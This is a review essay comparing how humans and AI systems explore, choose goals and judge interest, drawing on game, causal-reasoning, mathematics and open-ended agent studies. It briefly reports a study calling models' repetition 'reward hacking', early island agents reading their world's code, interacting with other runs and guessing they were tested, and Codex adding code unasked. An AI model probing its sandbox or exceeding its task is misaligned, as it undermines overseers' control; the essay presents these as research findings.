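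AlphaZero also weighs familiar ideas differently from human players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards. AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces than to winning back a pawn or getting the king to safety. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and protect the king, and these rules influence which ideas they consider in a given position. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero is more flexible because it never learned such rules.

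### Why chess is a special case

In chess, AlphaZero and people both learned the values of the pieces, the importance of king safety and mobility, and many standard opening moves. AlphaZero also combined known ideas in new ways and judged differently when each idea matters. So a learner can resemble people in important ways without learning from them.

However, AlphaZero had the same goal as human players and used the same board and rules. A queen is worth more than a pawn to anyone trying to win, because the rules let it do more. People also invented chess and refined its rules over centuries until it suited human players, so we would expect human concepts to work well in it. Both sides can see the whole board, and AlphaZero could play as many practice games as its designers had the computing power to run. Outside chess, an AI system might have different goals from humans, observe different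 things and get no feedback on a decision for years.

AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that learners with the same goal and environment will find many of the same concepts. It is much weaker evidence about learners with different goals, since even two chess programs would value different things if one of them played to lose.

### What reinforcement learning does to inherited priorities

Language models combine both kinds of learning, since they begin with human text and then learn from rewards. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its pretrained version. If p₀(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

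p(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in a familiar human way 99.9% of the time and in a strange way 0.1% of the time. If both earn the same reward, training doesn't change their shares, and the human way remains dominant. If the strange way earns 1 and the human way 0.5, the strange way rises to 13% with β = 0.1, and to 96% with β = 0.05. A method that the pretrained model would never try stays at zero, however good it is.

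In this idealised case, the model keeps human priorities where they don't affect the reward and loses them where something else earns more reward. Which happens more often in practice depends partly on whether reinforcement learning adds anything new or only strengthens what the model had already learned.

Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already had. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes evidence that even weak or random rewards can greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics. A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so the improvement presumably comes from methods the model already had, such as working through a problem in computer code. The survey also describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies that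 their pretrained versions lacked. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports a similar disagreement, including a finding that training with rewards may even reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

The pretrained model also influences the result of reinforcement learning. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites a study by Gandhi and colleagues in which models differed, after reinforcement learning, in how much they checked their work and went back to try another approach. This suggests that rewards alone don't determine how a model reasons.

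The most direct evidence that models become less like people with further training comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which tested how well models predict human behaviour. On average, pretrained models did better than versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The standardised differences were 0.11, 0.14 and 0.07 respectively, which are small by the usual conventions. But the gap for instruction-following models has grown from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next, even though the pretrained models have become better at predicting people. The paper argues against the explanation that further training makes models more consistent, so that they no longer reproduce the variety in human answers. If that were the reason, the models' most likely answers should still match people's as often as before.

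These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since developers also use human-written examples to teach models to follow instructions. And a model could predict what people do without sharing their priorities.

Training could also change a model's priorities without changing its concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* suggests that reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour without much altering the main features that a model represents. This is still uncertain because almost all the research on the dispute has measured models' outputs rather than changes in their representations, as *Capsule Lens* points out. If *Beyond the Black Box* is right, a coding model rewarded only for passing tests might keep the concept of readable code, which it learned from programmers' complaints, but write less and less of it. AlphaZero and the grandmasters similarly shared many concepts but differed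 over which mattered most in a position.

### Systems that find their own experience

Human influence should weaken further if systems choose their own training data. *Introducing PROWL*, from the AI company Odyssey, describes an agent that looks for situations in which a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will behave, makes surprising mistakes. The world model then trains on those mistakes, so what it learns next depends on its own weaknesses rather than on what people thought worth recording.

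Induction Labs used a related approach in a computer terminal, a text window for typing commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), a model chose what to explore, which produced up to five times more diverse states. A world model trained on this experience then outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test it had not trained on. The experiment used no human-supervised data "in that stage", so earlier stages may have used some. The result shows that experience a system finds for itself can be very useful, but not whether the system's concepts or priorities became less human.

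Even a system trained without human text could learn human priorities, because it explores an environment that people made. Programmers chose a terminal's commands, wrote its error messages and decided which files a computer should have. An agent that explored a terminal thoroughly would learn a lot about what programmers find useful. Developers also choose the training environments, and they usually want systems that do work people will pay for.

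A system that starts from human data may still not keep human habits. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played the board game Go, learned from human games before it improved by playing itself. In 2016, its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised him and the commentators. Self-play had taken it beyond its human examples, even though it was playing a human game with the usual goal of winning. An agent that spent years experimenting on deep-sea chemistry would be studying something that people had shaped much less than Go.

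## How humans and AI systems explore the same tasks

The most direct way to compare the priorities of people and AI systems is to give both the same choice of things to learn. Molinaro, August and colleagues did this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), using an "alchemy game" in which players choose which potions to learn to brew. They had five language models each play a written version 50 times, and compared them with 175 people who had played the game on a screen in an earlier study.

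### A free choice of potions

The game has six potions. On each turn the player picks one, chooses ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills. Four potions need two of four ingredients in the right order, so a blind guess is right one time in 12. The other two need all four ingredients in the right order, so a guess is right one time in 24. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player has 144 turns of free choice. A surprise test then covers all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes the player can work out from the others. People received no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, so those who learned several presumably did so mostly out of interest.

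| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in the test | Same potion as on the turn before | Equivalent number of equally popular potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

(The last column is calculated from the average entropy of each group's choices.)

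People explored widely. They tended to work out one recipe after another and then cycle through the potions, apparently to rehearse what they had learned. GPT-5 and Qwen3 were right more often than people during free choice but did far worse in the test, because they had mostly repeated a recipe that worked. In about half of its runs, GPT-5 made no mistakes in the 144 free turns. In those runs, it must have found a recipe during practice and then made little else. GPT-5 scored 22% in the test, the same as the average expected for a player who knew one easy recipe and guessed at the other five.

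Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but didn't learn to make it. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first in the list. As a result, most of its runs consisted almost entirely of either easy or hard potions, whereas people mixed the two. This difference is hidden by the averages, which show Claude choosing two-ingredient potions 62% of the time and people 61%.

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices, seems closer to people because it switched potions often, though much of that switching was random. When Molinaro and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, the rate at which Centaur repeated its last potion rose from 35% to 99%.

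Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It chose easy potions and switched between potions about as often as they did, and it also cycled through the potions. It learned all six recipes almost perfectly but solved the two new potions only 9% of the time, compared with 15% for people, who had learned fewer of the recipes. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result suggests that knowing the recipes better did not give Gemini a better grasp of how they were related.

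No model searched for recipes as people did. Many people tried the first and second ingredients on the screen, then the first and third, then the first and fourth, and so on. A player using this method needs to remember only the last attempt. People made such ordered attempts 13 times on average, and no model averaged more than four. The models could see a record of every earlier turn, so they needed the method less. This would fit Griffiths's view that people's habits come from their limits. But when Molinaro and colleagues cut the record to as few as 12 turns, the models searched no more systematically than before. Cutting the record only roughly imitates human forgetting, so this result is only weak evidence against Griffiths's view.

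### Whether the prompt was to blame

Molinaro and colleagues call the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 "reward hacking", because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label may be too harsh, since the prompt described a game "where you create potions by combining ingredients" and didn't ask anyone to learn all the recipes. An agent that wanted only to fill flasks would have no use for a second recipe once it had one that worked. Human participants may have guessed that the psychologists wanted to see them learn something.

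To test this kind of explanation, Molinaro and colleagues told three of the models to answer as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen3 hardly changed their behavior. Gemini overshot the human level, going through complete cycles of the potions about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

Asking the models to reason for up to 100 words before each choice had mixed effects. Qwen3 tried more potions and doubled its test score to 38%. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, picking the same potion again 98% of the time, but its test score still rose to 32%, so reasoning can improve a model's performance without making it explore more.

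The story around the game made little difference to most models. In one version, acrobatic moves replaced the potions, and in another, invented words such as "dax" and "blicket" replaced the main terms. GPT-5 still learned one thing and repeated it. Claude was an exception. Its success during free choice rose from 7% to 45% in the acrobatics version and to 17% with the invented words. All three versions have the same structure, so a single version of such a game is a poor basis for judging any one model.

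Results for some of the models differed on a second task, taken from an earlier study of how people stick to their goals. Players fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, but the net can hold only one kind, so changing to another kind means losing the catch so far. The offers change from round to round, and sometimes a player should give up a half-full net. People hold on too long. Molinaro and colleagues measured this by an indifference point, which is how much better giving up must be before a player is as likely to give up as to carry on. The ideal is 0. The average was 3.2 for people, 2.7 for Qwen3, 2.5 for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-5. Centaur, at −1.7, gave up too early. Claude changed animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

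Qwen3's score here was statistically indistinguishable from people's, but it filled fewer nets, partly because it was worse at choosing what to switch to. Gemini matched people on all three measures, but the human data for this task were already public, so they might have been in Gemini's training data.

All five of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the study includes one check on a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, which played the original game in a web browser, as people had. It changed potions slightly more often than GPT-5 but still picked the same potion again 84% of the time, compared with 54% for people. It also tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked, while GPT-5 had repeated recipes that worked. GPT-5.4 was right 27% of the time during free choice and 18% in the test. These results are hard to interpret because a model that misreads the browser screen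 could also repeat itself. Still, GPT-5.4 differed significantly from people on nearly every measure, so the gap may not be limited to older models.

### Finding out what sets off a machine

GPT-5 can explore well when its task is to find something out. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults and six language models a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could turn the machine on. Depending on the rule, the machine turned on when any nexiom was placed on it (OR) or only when all of them were on it together (AND). Participants had to identify the nexioms and the rule.

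Four objects allow 16 possible sets of nexioms, and two rules make 32 hypotheses. The information from a test is

log₂(N_before / N_after)

where N is the number of hypotheses that still fit the evidence. Suppose a player puts a single object on the machine. If the machine turns on, more than two thirds of the hypotheses are gone, which is worth nearly 2 bits. If it stays off, fewer than a third are gone, which is worth only about half a bit. Under an AND rule with two nexioms, a single object never turns the machine on, so the player learns slowly until he or she starts trying combinations.

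People evidently learn best when they see the results of tests they chose themselves. A third of the adults chose their own tests. The rest saw the results of somebody else's tests, and they either just watched or first proposed tests of their own. With the AND rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who just watched and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results of different ones.

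The next table shows how often adults and models that chose their own tests got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | AND rule | OR rule | Average number of tests in successful AND games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
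| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models stayed below the best human explorers on the AND rule, but they defined the best explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult, and when it succeeded, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults. However, its 24 games with each rule covered only six arrangements of the nexioms. The best explorers needed about 8.5 tests, fewer than GPT-5. Adults who failed on the AND rule seem to have stopped too soon. Adults averaged 9.6 tests overall and successful adults averaged 11.2, which implies about 6 for those who failed.

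The study can't show whether the models benefited from choosing their own tests, since none of them had to learn by watching.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that language-model agents reliably discover OR rules, where any one cause is enough, but fail on AND rules, where causes must act together. Adults show the same bias, but young children don't. The models may have learned it from text that adults wrote. But AND rules also take more tests to establish, whoever is testing, which explains part of the gap.

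GPT-5 investigated the machine carefully but made little attempt to learn about most of the potions. The instructions for the machine task specified what to find out, whereas players of the alchemy game had to decide that for themselves. The machine task therefore measured GPT-5's ability to explore, and the alchemy game measured its propensity to do so. The settings also differed, since GPT-5 played the alchemy game with minimal reasoning effort. Neither study can separate the effects of the prompt from those of training. One way to do so would be to tell the models in advance that they would be tested on all six potions, as Ten and colleagues told some of their players. If GPT-5 then learned all six, its earlier narrow focus would have come from how it interpreted the instructions. If it still brewed one potion 144 times, training would be the more likely cause.

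### People and trained explorers in an open world

Unlike language models, some AI agents are trained mainly to explore. Lidayan and colleagues compared such agents with people in Crafter, a simple game like Minecraft. Players can gather food, cut wood, make tools, mine coal and fight monsters. They have no assigned goal and no score. The study covered 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who could play for up to 20 minutes. Its final version appeared in the journal PNAS in November 2026.

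The agents started with random weights and learned by reinforcement. One kind received a reward for state entropy, another for something close to information gain, and a third for reaching the game's 'achievements', such as making a pickaxe. Lidayan and colleagues trained 13 agents of each kind for a million steps, while adults took about 2,700 actions on average and children about 1,300.

Adults explored more than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. Children did about as well as the agents rewarded for information gain, and saw more of the map. Only the agents rewarded for achievements matched the adults on any measure, and that measure, the average share of achievements per life, was close to what they were rewarded for. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, Lidayan and colleagues report that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions with the game as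 people did to reach similar levels.

People had a large head start, though. They knew what trees and axes were for, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. Lidayan and colleagues found that Minecraft experience made little difference to how well people did, because the games are different enough. But the study still compared people with years of experience to agents with none, so it doesn't show that human curiosity is a better drive than the agents' rewards.

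The agents rewarded for entropy had less of it than the other trained agents by the researchers' measure, which counted what the player was facing, what it was carrying and any improvement in its condition. But the agents' reward depended on everything in view, so they may have earned it from meaningless changes, as in the noisy-television problem. People seem to know without being told which changes rarely matter.

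The two versions of the study differ on which measures were linked to successful exploration in people. The 2025 version reported that people who got further had higher entropy and empowerment, but found no such link for information gain. In the PNAS version, all three were linked to progress in adults, but information gain was not linked to it in children. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but were worse at guessing which would work, and even fruitless actions count toward information gain. Both versions have the same number of participants, so the change must come from the analysis, and a link that depends on the analysis in a group of 24 is not very secure.

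Even the more consistent links don't show that people were seeking variety or control. A player's tools are part of the state, so anyone who makes more tools reaches more kinds of state and can do more in them. The high scores could therefore be a result of success rather than of what the players were seeking.

Some evidence suggests that explicit goals help players explore. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who made a larger share of goal statements, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.8. There was no such link for questions they asked themselves. This is a hint at most, because the sample is small and children who were more eager to explore may simply have stated more goals.

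### Which mathematics problems are interesting

Researchers can observe what people and models do in games, or ask them directly what they find interesting. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, and had 12 language models rate the same problems many times.

The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model. When the human group was split in two, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, there were only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", could have raised the correlation considerably if everybody found it dull.

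The models were much less varied than people. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of n ratings, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

W = (1/n) Σ |x_i − y_i|

Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, while a model rates it 50 three times. The averages are the same, but W is (30 + 0 + 30)/3, or 20. Most of the models were about that far from people. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were at 21.2 and 21.9, whereas two halves of the human group were only 9.5 apart. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the smallest models, was the closest to people at 12.4.

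Combining models brought them closer to people. The best combination, three models from the French company Mistral together with o3, came within 9.1 of people. Mishra and colleagues picked it from thousands, which favours lucky combinations, but they got almost the same distance when they chose combinations on some problems and tested them on others. A combination of GPT-5 and o3 was still 20.6 away, so the models need to differ from each other, and just having several is not enough.

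"Interesting" also seems to mean different things in people's and models' ratings. Difficulty explained about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings of interest, but at least 90% in the reasoning models' ratings, so for those models "interesting" seems to mean nearly the same thing as "hard". On the easier problems, they also wrote longer chains of reasoning about the ones they later rated as interesting. Because their ratings followed difficulty so closely, the longer reasoning may only reflect the extra time needed to understand a harder problem, rather than absorption in it.

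Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various reasons mattered to them, such as a problem being simple and elegant. For every reason, the competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". When asked each question 50 times, most models gave only one or two different answers.

After researchers removed the faulty problems written by models, people found the rest fairly interesting, with average ratings around 60 out of 100. But the models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best correlation was 0.34, too weak to rule out chance, and the models that had agreed most with people about human-written problems did no better than the others. The model-written problems also differed systematically from those in human competitions. Models may therefore be least reliable at predicting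 what interests people when they wrote the problems themselves.

### Language models as judges of interest

That weakness matters because developers already use language models to decide what other AI systems should explore. A method called OMNI uses a language model to judge which task would be interesting for an agent to learn next. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives the rationale that models trained on so much human text have already absorbed human ideas of what is worthwhile and new. Other systems use models to select research ideas or mathematical conjectures, because the systems can generate far more than anyone could read.

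Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested such judges against choices that mathematicians had made. Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in a form that computers can check, marks some theorems as the main results of their files. Other theorems appear on lists of important results or have their own names. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. It rated a main result higher than another theorem from the same field in 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

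A simple formula did slightly better, at 78%. It combined features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the number of layers of earlier results the theorem depends on. A long proof of a short statement counted in a theorem's favour, as did a proof that drew on several fields. Combining the formula with the judge raised this to 81%, so each contributed information that the other lacked. When the judge also had the proofs, it roughly matched the formula on main results and beat it on the lists. Gangloff attributes this to the judge's knowledge of which theorems people teach and survey.

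Mathematicians' choices turned out to have a lot in common, which helps to explain why a model can learn them. Gangloff fitted one set of weights for main results, listed theorems and named theorems together, and compared it with a separate set for each. The share of the signal that survives is

(A_common − ½) / (A_own − ½)

where A is the proportion of pairs that the weights put in the right order. For main results this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, and for the other two groups 98% or more. Individual authors had tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

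The judge did slightly better on 1,418 papers that came out after its release than on older ones, so it wasn't just remembering famous results. But it was asked to predict what mathematicians would think, so a good score shows that it can predict human interests, not that it would pursue them if it could choose. Similarly, GPT-5 could presumably have predicted that most players would get bored with brewing one potion.

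The judge was weaker on choices that an exploring system would have to make. It ranked a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above all the deliberately dull variants of it 45% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. For definitions, it chose the one that Mathlib marks as important in only 55% of pairs. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* also argues against relying on such judges, because a system that explores on its own will need to recognise promising ideas in areas that human intuition has not yet reached, where human text may be little help.

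Others besides the judge may also find definitions hard to assess. The features that worked for theorems gave only 61%, while how much a definition was later used gave 68%. People may not be able to tell whether a new definition is valuable until they have tried to prove things with it. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system should keep its new definitions provisionally and see which ones it ends up using.

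## What AI agents do when given no task

Players of the alchemy game could choose what to learn, but only from a list of six potions. In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) left the choice much more open. They gave each of 13 AI agents a body on its own copy of a simulated island and left it there for 30 hours without a goal.

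### Thirty hours on an island

The agents, all named Eko, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 through Claude Code, a program in which the model can write and run code. The island had platforms of various heights, twelve small cubes, a rock and a ring. The highest platform, the Spire, was too high to jump onto. An agent could walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. It perceived the island only through a text that listed the position, size, orientation and colour of everything on it.

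Each run began with the message "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, a program replied: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, after a five-minute warning, the program reset the island to its original state and cleared the model's context. Only the agent's folder carried over, so the agent could start the next hour by reading its notes. The folder contained a log of events, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent had written.

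The folder also contained a file, SOUL.md, that described the agent's character: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." According to the file, the agent also loved exploring and hated acting blindly.

Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire by climbing on stacked cubes or the rock, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. One agent spelled its name with 31 cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and rolled the rock at ten cubes set up as bowling pins. It spent most of its second 15 hours laying out patterns on the ground, including the constellations Orion and Cassiopeia. Another drew a figure an hour for 25 hours. Each time, it checked a list of its earlier figures to find something new, and it once chose a sailboat to go with an anchor it had drawn earlier. A third arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in it as the hour hand.

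Several agents made memorials. One threw the ring into the ocean by mistake and built a heart out of cubes in memory of the ring. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes another that lost the ring, the rock and a cube, then arranged four cubes in a diamond and walked to each point in turn. The same agent later built what it called a temple, with an altar. Some agents spent time doing nothing and answered each request to continue with a single full stop.

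Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four features of play. The agents made up their own rules, returned to old activities in new forms, treated objects as if they were something else, and pursued goals for their own sake. Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist whose work on animal play supplied some of these criteria, agrees that the agents meet some of them. Other researchers want more evidence of cognition and motivation before calling it play, according to *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone* (2026).

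### Whether the agents learned anything

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues compared the 13 agents with 13 new ones that were identical except that their notes were empty. The model's weights never changed, so the experienced agents could have learned only through their notes. Each agent had one hour for each of four tasks.

| Task | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
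| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two managed only 4 blocks | About the same, and all built more than 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so to build a third, an agent had to discover that the rock produces new cubes when it hits the ground hard enough. If experience made no difference, the experienced agents would have an advantage this large on the first task only about 2% of the time.

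To find out whether the notes caused the improvement, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files and tested the agent again, five times on each task. Without its notes on breaking the rock, one agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent took 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire with its notes intact, and 19 minutes without its notes on throwing in mid-jump. But it got more objects onto the Spire without those notes, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

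Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks on top of one another was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. When Cloos and colleagues deleted this belief, the agent built taller towers. The agent that drew a figure an hour had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and had warned its later self not to waste time on it. It never set foot on a platform, although other agents often climbed them. Its belief about jumping may have determined much of what it did for 30 hours, so its drawings are not clear evidence that it preferred drawing to climbing.

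These tests show that time on the island helped, but not that play was the reason. Cloos and colleagues did not test a third group that spent 30 hours practising or exploring systematically, and such agents might have learned more. One of the newcomers does show how aimless exploration can help. It built two towers, said it had reached the maximum, and went on to try things it had not done yet. While moving the rock around, it noticed a new cube. It worked out where the cube had come from and finished the hour with at least five towers.

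### A discovery the designers had not planned

Six agents found out that a block flies higher if the agent throws it while jumping upwards. Cloos and colleagues had not known that this was possible, because they had not written that part of the island's code themselves. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had added the rule without being asked. A block leaves the agent's hands with the velocity

v_block = s d + 6 u + 0.35 v_body

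where s is the speed the agent asks for (10 at most), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and v_body is the agent's own velocity. If the agent throws a block straight up at speed 10, the block leaves at 16 when the agent is standing still, at 19.5 when it is rising at 10, and at 12.5 when it is falling at 10.

In its sixth hour, one agent threw a block during a jump, and the block reached a height of 32 instead of the 26 the agent had predicted. The agent guessed that the block had taken on some of the agent's upward speed. But the block had also started from higher up, which could have explained some of the extra height. To separate the two explanations, the agent threw the block again while falling. The higher starting point would still add height, but the agent's downward speed would reduce it. The block reached 16.3, lower than the 19.6 from a standing throw, so the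 guess was right.

Not all of the agents' science was this good. The same agent tried several moments of release and called the earliest one it tried "OPTIMAL", although an earlier one might have been better. An agent also compared throws that were not comparable and concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the island has no aerodynamics.

The discovery matters here because the rule was specific to the island, so nobody could have learned it from human text. The agents investigated it using a method familiar from any introduction to science, making predictions and running a test that could have proved them wrong.

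### How much the instructions explain

The project's website, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal". But the disposition was in the agent's instructions. If a model is told that it is curious and easily bored, and then explores and keeps changing its activity, it may only be acting out that description.

Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more Claude agents without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the file to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and these agents did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT agents also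 spent more time than the Claude agents resting or working on their files. SOUL.md therefore probably explains little of the variety in the Claude agents' activities.

But the control runs did not remove every hint. The agents still got a message to continue whenever they stopped, and their notes file still came with a template. Its instructions were to mark each belief as verified or as a hypothesis, and to write down what would confirm or refute it, which gave the agents some reason to run experiments.

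The messages to continue matter even more. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often signalled that it was finished, and that in longer sessions agents became less active and got stuck in idle loops, so the researchers cleared the context every hour. The experiment therefore shows what the agents chose to do when prompted to continue, but it is poor evidence that they would have kept exploring by themselves, as a curious child might.

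The comparison between companies has weaknesses too. Each model ran in its own company's coding program, which could account for part of the difference. The counts also depend on a fixed list of activities and on how Claude Opus 4.7, the model most of the agents ran on, sorted the agents' behavior into it. Some of the behavior of the other companies' agents fits the list badly. One Kimi agent carried the ring onto a platform, put four cubes around it, dropped a fifth through the hole and named the result the Ring Shrine. This is very close to what the Claude agents did on the ground.

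One GPT agent put four cubes at the compass points of the island as markers. The hourly reset moved them back, so the agent put them out again every hour for 29 hours, walking about 400 metres each time. Nothing used the markers except checking programs the agent had written itself. Another GPT agent kept walking back to walls it already knew it couldn't climb, and recorded to two decimal places where it got stuck. These activities look more like maintaining software than like play, which could be a habit from heavy training on coding.

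The agents could also choose only from what Cloos and colleagues had left accessible. In early runs, before the researchers sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the code that defined their world, and some found other runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from folder names that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it might be testing. One would expect this behavior from the argument for instrumental convergence, but also from a coding assistant that has learned to look through the files around it.

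### Agents left with only a memory

In an earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory for storing and looking up notes and a channel for messaging a human operator, who wrote only in reply. The agents had no world to explore. Szeider told each agent in the prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's last words in one cycle became its starting point in the next.

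Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent reviewed what it knew about how ants find their way and thought of a "negative pheromone" that would warn ants off a bad path. It turned the idea into an algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but it found four bugs by reasoning through the code step by step. A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. A Claude Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus,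 the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and applied it to itself.

The models were consistent partly because Szeider set the temperature close to zero, which reduces randomness. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 both ran at exactly zero, yet GPT-5 did the same kind of thing in every run while Grok did something different each time. However, each model had only three runs, and the patterns overlap. For example, Grok's project was a simulation of emotions.

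Eleven of the 18 agents made themselves their subject, whereas the Claude agents on the island mostly occupied themselves with cubes and rocks. The models and prompts differed, but so did the agents' surroundings. An agent with only its own notes to look at has few subjects as readily available as itself. The operator's replies also steered some runs. For example, the Opus agent began to write about how limits give life meaning after the operator mentioned being mortal.

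Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for this behavior. People have written many stories and essays in which a machine wakes up alone and wonders what it is. A prompt telling a model that it is an autonomous agent without a task resembles the start of such a story, and the model may continue it.

### Telling an interest from an imitated theme

The same explanation fits much of what happened on the island. A human child would recognise nearly everything Eko made, and hearts, sailboats, basketball and memorials are all common in human text. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the study, told Wright that Eko was like "an alien animal". But he also said, according to *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone*, that the system hadn't "suddenly magically" decided to play and had learned from human culture and from its training at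 Anthropic.

A small model shows imitation in a simpler form. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent running on Qwen3-4B to set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that check for square numbers, all standard exercises for beginners. It explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and if it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task again. It seems to have been producing typical examples of a task, and it showed little sign of curiosity.

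An AI agent could be interested in something it learned about from humans. A girl who loves basketball learned the game from other people, but she gives up other things to play it, cares whether the ball really went in, and gets bored with shots that have become too easy. Evidence that an AI agent is interested in something would have to be similar behavior over time.

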